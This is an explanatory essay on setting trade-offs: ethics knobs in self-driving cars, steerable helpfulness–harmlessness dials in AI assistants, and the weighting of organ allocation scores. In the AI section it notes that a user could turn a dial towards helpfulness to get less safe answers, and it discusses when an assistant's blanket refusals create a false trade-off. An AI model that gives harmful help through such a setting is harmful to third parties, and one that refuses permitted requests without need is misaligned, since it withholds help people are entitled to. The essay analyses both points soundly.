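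The designer must still make some decisions, whatever the knob setting. If a car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, its passenger is safe either way, so *x* doesn't affect the choice. Contissa and colleagues would have the car minimise expected deaths. They contrast this with a rule inspired by John Rawls, which minimises the highest risk that any one person faces. If driving on gives one pedestrian a 90% chance of dying, and swerving gives each of three passers-by a 60% chance, the Rawlsian car swerves, although that doubles the expected deaths from 0.9 to 1.8. Contissa and colleagues find this counterintuitive. A person who didn't know which of the four they would be would have a 22.5% chance of dying if the car drove on and a 45% chance if it swerved.

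### The case for a common setting

Contissa and colleagues report that critics of personal settings think a mandatory setting that minimises the risk of harm would be in society's considered interest. As a simplified example of why, suppose that a city of a million people has ten crashes a year in which a car must kill either its one passenger or two pedestrians, and that every resident has the same chance as any other of being in each position. Each resident then has ten chances in a million of being the passenger and twenty of being one of the pedestrians. The table gives a resident's yearly risk of death, in chances per million.

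| | Other cars are impartial | Other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Resident's own car is impartial | 10 | 30 |
| Resident's own car protects its passenger | 0 | 20 |

A resident lowers their own risk by choosing a car that protects its passenger, whatever everyone else chooses. If all residents do so, each faces a risk of 20, compared with 10 under a common impartial setting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Letting each owner choose a setting therefore leaves them all worse off by their own standards.

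The example assumes that everyone walks as much as they ride. A resident who never walks is safest if all cars protect their passengers, and one who never rides is safest if all cars are impartial. A common setting would still save lives overall, but it would no longer be better for every person.

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, found a similar conflict in six online surveys of people in the United States. In one survey of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, approval averaged 23% when the sacrifice would save a single pedestrian. But when 259 people imagined riding with somebody else, such as a relative, they were less willing to buy the kind of car they had praised. On a scale up to 100, their median likelihood of buying was 50 for a car that protected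 its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice the respondent and a family member to save more people.

Most respondents didn't want the law to settle the matter. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without a regulation requiring it to minimise casualties and 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a regulation might lead to more deaths by delaying the switch to safer cars. Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year, and self-driving cars would reduce them to 100 with personal settings or 90 with a mandatory one. If the mandate delayed the switch by one year, 900 more people would die, and at 10 lives saved a year, it would take 90 years to make up the loss. This worry depends on how well the surveys predict behaviour. The respondents were imagining a product none of them could buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues caution that opinion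 may change.

Later experiments suggest that the conflict narrows as more lives are at stake. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, asked people to judge crashes as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. In their first experiment, with 325 participants, passengers were the least willing to sacrifice the passenger and pedestrians the most. When five or ten pedestrians were in danger, participants in the pedestrian and observer roles no longer differed significantly. Across the experiments, most participants in every role preferred to save several others over themselves. A further experiment used indirect questions to test whether people were only trying to look good, and found no sign of it. The first sample was young and about three-quarters female, so its exact percentages may not apply to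 car buyers.

Evidence from outside traffic also suggests that letting people choose can be less efficient. In *Self-nudging is more ethical, but less efficient than social nudging*, Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman (2023) had 1,080 people play a ten-day game in which they could contribute to a common good or keep their money. Some set their own default contribution, while others started from a default of full cooperation or none. The researchers judged self-chosen defaults more ethical but less efficient than a default chosen to promote cooperation.

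*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both personal and mandatory settings and argues that cars should have no ethics settings. But a car without one still has to respond when a crash is unavoidable. If it always brakes in a straight line, for example, somebody has still chosen a rule about whom to endanger. The strongest reason for such a rule may be that it is simple and predictable, a benefit that the argument about death tolls leaves out.

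### Training an assistant with a dial

The same question arises for AI assistants when helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness. Developers can train a steerable model, which lets users or developers change the balance between objectives after training. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) studied one method for training such models, multi-objective direct preference optimisation, in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*

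The method starts from a model that already gives reasonable answers, and from pairs of answers in which one is more helpful than the other. Training changes how likely the model is to give each answer. The more it raises the probability of one answer relative to the other, the larger the gap *T* between the total scores that the model implicitly assigns to them. The method treats this total as a weighted sum. If *G* is the gap in helpfulness, *m* is the gap on the second objective and *α* is the weight on helpfulness, then

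*T* = *α* × *G* + (1 − *α*) × *m*

A separate reward model supplies *m*. The trainer rearranges the equation to find the *G* that the model's current probabilities imply, then adjusts the model until this *G* fits the helpfulness comparisons.

For example, suppose the more helpful of two answers is ahead by 1 on helpfulness but behind by 2 on harmlessness. At *α* = 0.5, *T* is −0.5, so training makes the more harmless answer more likely. At *α* = 0.8, *T* is 0.4, so training makes the more helpful answer more likely. The preference switches at *α* = 2/3, where the exchange rate between the objectives, (1 − *α*)/*α*, is 0.5.

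Each value of *α* requires its own training run, but each run produces only a small add-on to a shared model, so a developer can store many of them. For a user who wants a value in between, the developer can use the nearest trained model or average the add-ons for the values on either side.

### Which goals conflict?

Tsoi and Dönmez paired helpfulness with seven other objectives. People had rated the answers for four of the pairs, and the AI model GPT-4 had rated them for the other three. Before training, Tsoi and Dönmez measured how often the two objectives favoured different answers, and how closely the starting model's scores on them were correlated. For verbosity, they trained both towards longer answers and towards shorter ones.

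| Second objective | Rated by | Pairs in conflict | Correlation | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | people | 3% | 0.98 | all 5 |
| Coherence | people | 7% | 0.91 | all 5 |
| Complexity | people | 20% | 0.10 | 2 of 5 |
| Verbosity (longer) | people | 23% | −0.16 | 1 of 6 |
| Verbosity (shorter) | people | 77% | 0.16 | none of 6 |
| Honesty | GPT-4 | 18% | 0.85 | none of 5 |
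| Instruction-following | GPT-4 | 16% | 0.88 | none of 5 |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 19% | 0.81 | none of 5 |

These counts seem to leave out small gains. For complexity, both average scores were higher than the starting model's at all five weights, though helpfulness rose by as little as 0.005.

When helpfulness was paired with correctness, the model trained at *α* = 0.1 scored higher on both than the models trained at any other weight. Its helpfulness rose from 0.621 to 0.702, compared with 0.668 at *α* = 0.8, so even a user who cares only about helpfulness would do better with the model trained mainly for correctness. Tsoi and Dönmez say that a dial for such a pair would offer a false choice. With brevity, by contrast, the average answer grew from 41 words to 217 as *α* rose from 0.1 to 0.8, and each gain in helpfulness came with a loss of concision. A dial for that pair could be useful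 to users who disagree about the value of short answers.

Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflicted in a separate set of tests. As *α* increased from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, the average helpfulness score rose from −2.24 to 8.48 and the harm score from −2.37 to 13.20. None of these six models was both more helpful and less harmful than another.

Even so, the dial was unreliable between those steps. A model trained directly at *α* = 0.7 scored 3.54 for helpfulness and 10.58 for harm, whereas the one at 0.6 scored 4.47 and 9.86. A user who asked for slightly more helpfulness would have got less of it and more harm. Tsoi and Dönmez judged their shortcuts by how closely they matched direct training, and averaging two add-ons came closest overall. But direct training sometimes produced a model that was worse than another on both measures, so a shortcut that doesn't match it isn't necessarily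 worse.

Each model was trained only once, so chance may explain some of these irregularities. The models dated from 2023 and had seven billion parameters, and other AI models did all the scoring. Larger and more recent assistants may have different conflicts.

### Conflicts that a better system removes

The objectives in the three pairs that GPT-4 had rated usually favoured the same answers, but they look like conflicts in the table. The trained models had been giving long, repetitive answers, averaging about 970 words in the worst case. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated new answers from the same models with a penalty for repetition, the answers were less than half as long, and the average scores on both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15. Honesty and instruction-following now improved along with helpfulness at every weight, but truthfulness remained below the starting model's score.

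For two of the three pairs, the apparent trade-off came largely from poor output that the dial could not fix. However, the same reward model scored both sets of answers, and it may just penalise repetition. Tsoi and Dönmez say that only an independent evaluator could settle whether the new answers were really better.

Refusals can create a false trade-off too. Suppose 100 people ask an assistant about safe doses of a common painkiller, of whom 95 are looking after someone and 5 want to cause harm. If the assistant can only refuse or answer in full, answering helps the 95 but also assists the 5, and refusing does neither. A designer who thinks assisting one person to do harm cancels the benefit of helping 5 people will have the assistant answer, while one who thinks it cancels the benefit of helping 50 will have it refuse.

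Now suppose the assistant can also give a safe partial answer, with the normal dose, the warning signs of an overdose and advice to call a doctor, but without the lethal dose. If this helps 90 people and assists no harm, it dominates refusal. Answering in full helps only five more people and assists five to do harm, so it is better only for someone with an exchange rate below 1. Both designers should now choose the partial answer for these requests, even though their values still differ. An assistant can't achieve such figures on every subject, because for some dangerous requests any useful part of the answer is also the harmful part.

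Better training can produce similar gains, though not always. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three newer small models to be helpful and harmless. Their method picks the comparisons whose labels are predicted to change the model most, and chooses which objective to label each one for. Compared with the same number of randomly chosen labels, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's average score over the two objectives from 9.37 to 10.72 and its score on the weaker objective from 5.43 to 6.74, so the score on the stronger objective also rose, from about 13.3 to 14.7. With Llama-3.2-3B, the weaker score doubled from 3.79 to 7.66, but the stronger one fell from about 12.8 to 9.8. If the same objective was the weaker one under both methods, Qwen improved on both objectives, while Llama improved on one at the expense of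 the other.

### Limits that users can't change

When helpfulness and harmlessness really conflict, letting each user choose the balance between them has the same flaw as the selfish car. The person who gets the help decides how much harm to accept in return, but someone else may suffer that harm. Tsoi and Dönmez warn that someone could turn the setting towards helpfulness to get less safe answers.

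Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that a weighted sum suits only objectives that people may legitimately trade against each other. A user can trade brevity for detail, but an assistant's helpfulness does not make up for revealing someone's private data. They want a system to work out which objectives apply to a request, whose interests count and which requirements it must treat as constraints before it optimises anything. The system could then answer, ask a question, refuse or refer the matter to a person.

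OpenAI's *Model Spec* lets users and developers adjust a model's behaviour only within fixed limits. A legal cap on the ethical knob would work similarly, as would the German government's ethics guidelines for self-driving cars. According to Mayer and colleagues, those guidelines forbid sacrificing people who did not create the traffic risk, such as pedestrians, to save those who did. Under that rule, an owner in Germany could still have a knob, but not one with an egoistic mode.

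A fixed limit can be too strict for an assistant, as it can be in medicine. An assistant that refused every request with some chance of leading to harm would refuse nearly everything, including most questions about chemistry. Developers therefore have to decide which kinds of help to rule out and how likely harm must be before the assistant refuses. They can't leave that decision to each user, because a user who wanted to harm someone would set the limit to allow it.

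## How is one setting chosen when it must serve everyone?

A health service can give Ann, Ben and Cara different thresholds as long as it has enough treatment for all of them. Donor organs are too scarce for that. A liver given to one patient can't go to anyone else on the waiting list, so a single rule has to rank all the patients, however each of them weighs benefit against harm.

### Sharing livers

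Much of the dispute about allocating livers concerns distance. Offering each liver to the sickest patient in the country makes access more equal between regions, but long journeys cost more and can damage the organ. In *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues (2019) compared allocation rules by simulating them on the same patients, using US registry records of waiting lists and donated livers from 2010 and 2011. They ran each rule 20 times and averaged the results. Wang says they tried hundreds of configurations.

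The rules came from seven families. One divides the country into districts. Several others draw circles around the donor's hospital and give priority to patients in the smaller circles. Another puts the most urgent cases within 600 nautical miles first, then ranks everyone else by a score:

score = severity of illness − *k* × distance from the donor's hospital

*k* is the number of severity points subtracted for each mile of distance. Suppose one patient has a severity of 35 and is 500 miles away, while another has a severity of 28 and is 100 miles away. At *k* = 0.01 they score 30 and 27, so the sicker patient gets the liver. At *k* = 0.02 they score 25 and 26, so the nearer patient gets it.

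For each rule, Bertsimas and colleagues recorded deaths before and after transplant, the number of transplants, how far the livers travelled and what share went by air. They also measured how much the typical severity of illness at transplant varied between places, since large differences suggest that patients in some places have to become sicker before they get a liver. Wang reports that they plotted these outcomes as frontiers and left the policy community to choose among the undominated rules, meaning those where no alternative does better on one outcome without doing worse on another.

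They also tried a different way of predicting which patients would die soon. In a simulation that kept the existing districts, it reduced deaths by an average of 418 a year compared with the standard severity score. People who disagree about *k* could still agree to adopt the better prediction if it made no other outcome worse.

In February 2020, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which oversees transplantation in the United States, replaced its regional boundaries for livers with circles. *US Population Size and Outcomes of Adults on Liver Transplant Waiting Lists* describes the criticism that a circle of 150 nautical miles covers the whole mid-Atlantic region when centred on Philadelphia, but mostly thinly populated land when centred on Salt Lake City. One of the seven families in the simulation sizes its circles by the number of patients instead. Whether that is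 fairer depends on which inequality people object to, and a frontier can help them judge this only if one of its objectives measures that inequality.

### How the lung score got its weights

The US Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) used to sort patients waiting for a lung into 36 classes. A patient 249 nautical miles from the donor with an identical blood type came before one 251 nautical miles away with a compatible type, even if the second was much sicker. In *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, a briefing for OPTN's board, Miller and Alcorn (2021) proposed replacing the classes with a single score. Each patient would get a rating from 0 to 1 on each of several attributes, and the score would be the weighted sum of those ratings.

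OPTN's lung committee gathered evidence about the weights in several ways. A research firm estimated the weights implied by the old rules. In summer 2020, OPTN invited patients, professionals and the public to compare the attributes two at a time, on a scale from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme importance). A method called the analytic hierarchy process turned these comparisons into percentages. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) reports that 196 people took part, of whom 44% worked at transplant hospitals and 31% were patients or their relatives. The committee's members did the exercise too, and OPTN (2021) published their results beside the options it sent for simulation. The last column of the table gives the weights OPTN adopted.

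| Attribute | Implied by old rules | Community | Committee | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (survival without a transplant) | 7% | 18% | 29% | 25% |
| Survival after a transplant | 3% | 19% | 13% | 25% |
| Being hard to match | 5% | 18% | 17% | 15% |
| Being under 18 | 4% | 22% | 31% | 20% |
| Having donated an organ | none | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| Efficient placement, including distance | 81% | 10% | 6% | 10% |

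The 81% figure is so high partly because it compares a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Alcorn notes that over more realistic distances, proximity still counted for more than anything else, but for far less than 81%.

The community figures give equal weight to six groups of respondents. Counting each person equally would have given more influence to hospital professionals, the largest group. The weighting mattered because the groups disagreed. When respondents divided 100% between urgency and survival after a transplant, the general public gave urgency 36% and hospital professionals gave it 56%. Staff of the organisations that recover organs ranked rewarding previous donors first, while every other group ranked it last or second to last.

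The committee then had ten sets of weights simulated in two rounds. The second round measured survival over five years after the transplant instead of one, partly because people had said one year was too short. Meanwhile, Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues developed a faster way to explore the options, described in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*. They simulated 10,000 randomly chosen sets of weights and trained simple models to predict 47 outcomes from the weights. A computer could then find within seconds the weights that minimised deaths on the waiting list while keeping other outcomes within set limits. They argue that people can debate target outcomes more usefully than weights, which amount to "mixing apples & oranges".

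They varied the limit on how far lungs travel and traced the trade-off between distance and deaths. Lowering the weight on efficient placement reduced deaths, but below about 10% each further reduction in deaths required much more travel. They recommended 10%, and the committee adopted it. The curve shows where returns diminish, but choosing to stop there is a value judgement. In the earlier table of five settings, returns also fall sharply after C, but Cara would still be right, at her own rate, to want D. The search also included other value judgements. For example, it gave equal weight to survival with and without a transplant, at the committee's request.

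The weights have consequences that are easy to miss. The committee wondered how much more urgent an adult's case would have to be to outrank a child's if everything else were equal. Under the adopted weights, the difference would have to be more than 20/25, or 80% of the urgency scale. Under the weights from the committee's own exercise, it would have had to be more than 31/29, which exceeds the whole scale, so no adult could have overtaken a child through urgency alone.

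### What the lung score was expected to do

The United States has used the new score to allocate every lung from a deceased donor since 9 March 2023. Papalexopoulos and colleagues predicted that it would prevent 62 deaths a year on the waiting list, a fall of about 20%. The registry that runs OPTN's official simulations predicted 87, or about 40%. The registry also expected many more transplants for children and fewer for people aged 65 or over, so the new score was probably worse than the old rules for some patients.

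These figures are forecasts, and the gap between them is a reason for caution. Another reason is that doctors may respond to a new rule in ways a simulation leaves out, so the setting that is best for how hospitals behave today may no longer be best once they adapt to it. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* reports that OPTN changed its rules for hearts in 2018 to help patients at high risk of dying, including those on short-term mechanical support. Use of such support then rose, but by different amounts at different hospitals, which may have made access less equal between places.

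### Limits and good-enough standards

A committee that can't agree on how much benefit justifies a given harm may still agree on a limit. Lin (2025) proposes such a limit for allocating livers in *A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation*. The rule maximises the expected benefit after a transplant, with two restrictions. It acts on a predicted difference between patients only if the prediction is reliable enough, and it never passes over someone who is likely to die soon for the sake of a marginal or uncertain gain. Somebody must still decide how likely death has to be and which gains are marginal. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* summarises the philosopher Robert Veatch's view that duties such as treating people equally should rank above producing the most benefit, and so limit how that benefit is pursued.

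Limits can also conflict, so that no set of weights satisfies all of them. In that case, Papalexopoulos and colleagues' method finds the policy that comes closest, and users can specify how much each kind of shortfall matters. The committee would therefore have to decide on exchange rates again, but only between shortfalls.

Another approach, which economists call satisficing, is to look for a setting that is good enough for everybody. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each insist on at least two-thirds of the score they would get from their favourite among A to D. Only B qualifies, giving Ann 100% of her best score, Ben 91% and Cara 78%. C fails because it gives Ann only 25%. These percentages stay the same whether the service counts a needed or an unnecessary treatment as one unit, because changing the unit multiplies all of a person's scores by the same number.

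However, they depend on what counts as zero, which here is treating no one. If the service currently treats everyone, people might measure their gains from there. Ann's score rises from −350 to −80 under D, which is 69% of the largest rise available to her. Ben gets 83% of his and Cara 100%, so D qualifies. B no longer qualifies, because Cara prefers treating everyone to B. D therefore replaces B as the only acceptable setting under the same standard.

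### Minimising the largest regret

The service could instead choose the setting that gives nobody a very large complaint. A person's regret is the difference between the score they get and the best score they could have had. The minimax regret rule selects the setting whose largest regret is smallest. With a needed treatment worth one unit to each person, the regrets are:

| Setting | Ann | Ben | Cara | Largest |
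|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 31 | 48.2 | 48.2 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| C | 30 | 0 | 6 | 30 |
| D | 120 | 10 | 0 | 120 |

The rule selects B. Cara has the largest complaint under B, but it is smaller than Ann's under C.

This result also depends on the scale. If an unnecessary treatment counts as one unit instead, the largest regrets are 2,410 for A, 960 for B, 300 for C and 240 for D, so the rule selects D. If each person's scores run from 0 for their worst setting to 1 for their best, the rule selects C, whose largest regret is 0.25, compared with about 0.40 for B. Adding up scores on the same three scales also gave B, D and C, so minimising regret still requires comparing one person's loss with another's.

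Another drawback of the rule is that it ignores how many people each setting helps or harms. If the group contained a thousand people like Ben and only one each like Ann and Cara, the rule would still select B on the first scale, although a thousand people would prefer C. Someone who wants the most benefit overall will not accept this, though someone who thinks the service should first avoid imposing a heavy loss on anyone may.

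### Weighting moral views

The three rates can also represent one official's uncertainty. Suppose she is 40% confident in a moral view on which 0.5 is the right rate for everyone, 35% confident in a view that supports 0.1, and 25% confident in one that supports 0.02. She could weight each view's score for a setting by her confidence in that view, and choose the setting with the highest total. This method, which philosophers call maximising expected choiceworthiness, treats uncertainty about values like uncertainty about facts.

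With a needed treatment as the unit, B scores 55.6 and C scores 49, so she should choose B. With an unnecessary treatment as the unit, C scores highest, at 1,278 to D's 1,246. She faces the same problem that arises between people, because the three views provide no way to compare how much is at stake on each.

She could avoid the comparison by following the view she finds most plausible, which would again lead to B. But she would then be acting on a view she thinks is probably wrong and ignoring how bad B is according to the other views.

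Extreme views cause another difficulty. If she thinks there is even a 1% chance that harming anyone is infinitely bad, every setting that risks an unnecessary treatment has an infinitely bad expected score, so she should treat no one. Few people would let a view they almost entirely reject decide the matter. She could limit how much any view can count, but setting that limit means choosing a scale.

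### Asking people before drawing the frontier

Some researchers think the people affected should say what they value before anyone calculates a trade-off. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2022) sets out six questions for them to answer. The first five are how the decision maker benefits, how the people subject to the decisions benefit, which groups to compare, who within those groups has an equal claim, and what distribution would be just. The answers define two objectives, the decision maker's utility and a fairness score. The sixth question is how much of one to give up for the other.

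Their example is a bank that grants or refuses loans. An applicant gets +10 from a loan they repay and −5 from one they can't repay. Refusal is worth −1 to someone who would have repaid and 0 to someone who would not, so an applicant is better off with a loan if their chance of repaying is above about 31%. The bank charges 10% interest and loses the whole loan if the borrower defaults, so it makes a profit only when the chance is above about 91%. Stating the utilities first therefore shows that the two sides disagree about applicants whose chance of repaying is between those two figures.

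The imagined representatives of the applicants then decide that only people who will repay have a claim to benefit. They define fairness as the average utility of women or of men in this category, whichever is lower. Because this definition leaves out defaulters, the fairness score excludes the harm of default, which the representatives had already agreed to count as −5. A bank that lent to everybody would therefore get the highest possible score.

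Hertweck and colleagues tested about 40,800 pairs of thresholds on German credit data. Most points on the frontier would lose the bank money. They suggest that three of the profitable points might seem good compromises, because moving further towards profit would reduce fairness a lot for a small gain in profit. But they concede that they have "no principled solution" for deciding how much of one objective to give up for the other. The final choice only reflects how much the people consulted care about fairness and mind losing utility. Linking fairness measures to philosophical theories does not settle such value judgements, but Baumann says in his doctoral dissertation, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), that it reveals the ones implicit in technical choices.

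Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, likewise define everyone's utilities first, then show the frontier to the people involved before they commit to a policy. On similar lending data, they found that a bank with separate thresholds for each group could keep about 98% of its maximum utility when fairness meant doing as well as possible for the worse-off group, but less than 75% when it meant exactly equal utility for both groups. These results suggest why the order matters, since an official who promised perfect equality before seeing the frontier might not have known how much utility the bank would lose.

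Gupta and colleagues say they don't aim to prescribe a single optimal policy. They set the bank's utility themselves, as expected profit, so the example doesn't test whether real stakeholders could agree on a utility. If stakeholders disagreed, or changed their stated utilities after seeing which policies those utilities favoured, the method would need a way to resolve this.

### Legitimate without being optimal

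A fair procedure may give people a reason to accept a setting they do not consider best. A voter whose candidate loses a fair election can think the winner is a poor choice and still accept the result. The winner is legitimate in this sense, even if nobody has shown that they were the best candidate.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara agree to settle on a threshold by majority vote. C wins, and Ann gets a score of 10 instead of the 40 she would have had under B. She can still believe that B is better, but she has good reason to accept C because she had the same vote as the others, they heard her reasons, and she would have expected them to accept B if it had won. If the three had instead agreed to minimise the largest regret on the first scale, they would have had equally good reason to accept B. So either setting could be legitimate, depending on which procedure they had agreed to, but B and C can't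 both be the single best setting by the same measure. If a medical director imposed C in secret, Ann could fairly complain about how he did it, even if C were the best setting by some good measure.

OPTN's work on lung allocation had several features of a fair procedure. It published its reasoning and simulations, offered an online tool showing how sample patients would rank under different weights, and invited comments before the board voted. AOPO, an association of organ recovery organisations, responded to a direct question about whether survival on the waiting list should count the same as survival after a transplant or twice as much. An ethics paper from OPTN (2021) considered transparency alongside utility and equity.

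The consultation was much more limited than a vote, however. The 196 participants chose to take part and spent an average of eight minutes on the exercise, and Alcorn warned the committee not to treat it as a public opinion survey. Most of those who answered as patients had already received a transplant or were related to someone who had. People still waiting had more to lose from the new weights, and people who had died waiting could not answer.

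Developers who want more answers than people have time to give may have software answer instead. In *SEED-SET*, Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026) test autonomous systems, such as firefighting drones, against preferences learned from pairwise comparisons. They assume that people report their views honestly and that those views stay fixed. To save time and money, they have a language model make the comparisons on people's behalf, following a written description of what those people want. If the model predicts their answers well, it could help a designer find a good setting, but it adds little to the setting's legitimacy because it gives those people no say in the decision.

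A critic can object that choosing a procedure is itself a value judgement. Majority voting selects C and minimax regret, on the first scale, selects B, so anyone who knows the three patients' rates can tell whom each procedure favours. Alcorn's choice between counting respondents equally and counting groups equally was a judgement about whose opinion should matter. If people vote on which procedure to use, they need a procedure for that vote too, and so on without end.

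The critic is right that no procedure is neutral, but if people have good reason to accept a procedure, they also have a reason to accept its results. People who disagree about an outcome often agree on how to decide it, and the series of votes about votes can stop wherever they agree. Two chess players who both want the white pieces can toss a coin without proving that this is the best possible method. Agreement is easier when people adopt a procedure before they know whom it will favour, or when they expect to use it many times and win sometimes.

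This reply is less convincing when the same people always lose. If Ann is outvoted on every threshold the service sets, she can reasonably ask for a different procedure, such as taking turns. A fair vote also cannot justify every result. Denying Ann treatment altogether would not become acceptable because Ben and Cara outvoted her two to one. The lung committee worked under a federal regulation that requires OPTN to distribute organs equitably and restricts how much geography can count, whatever the committee's members prefer. Such restrictions are value judgements too, but people with very different exchange rates can support them.
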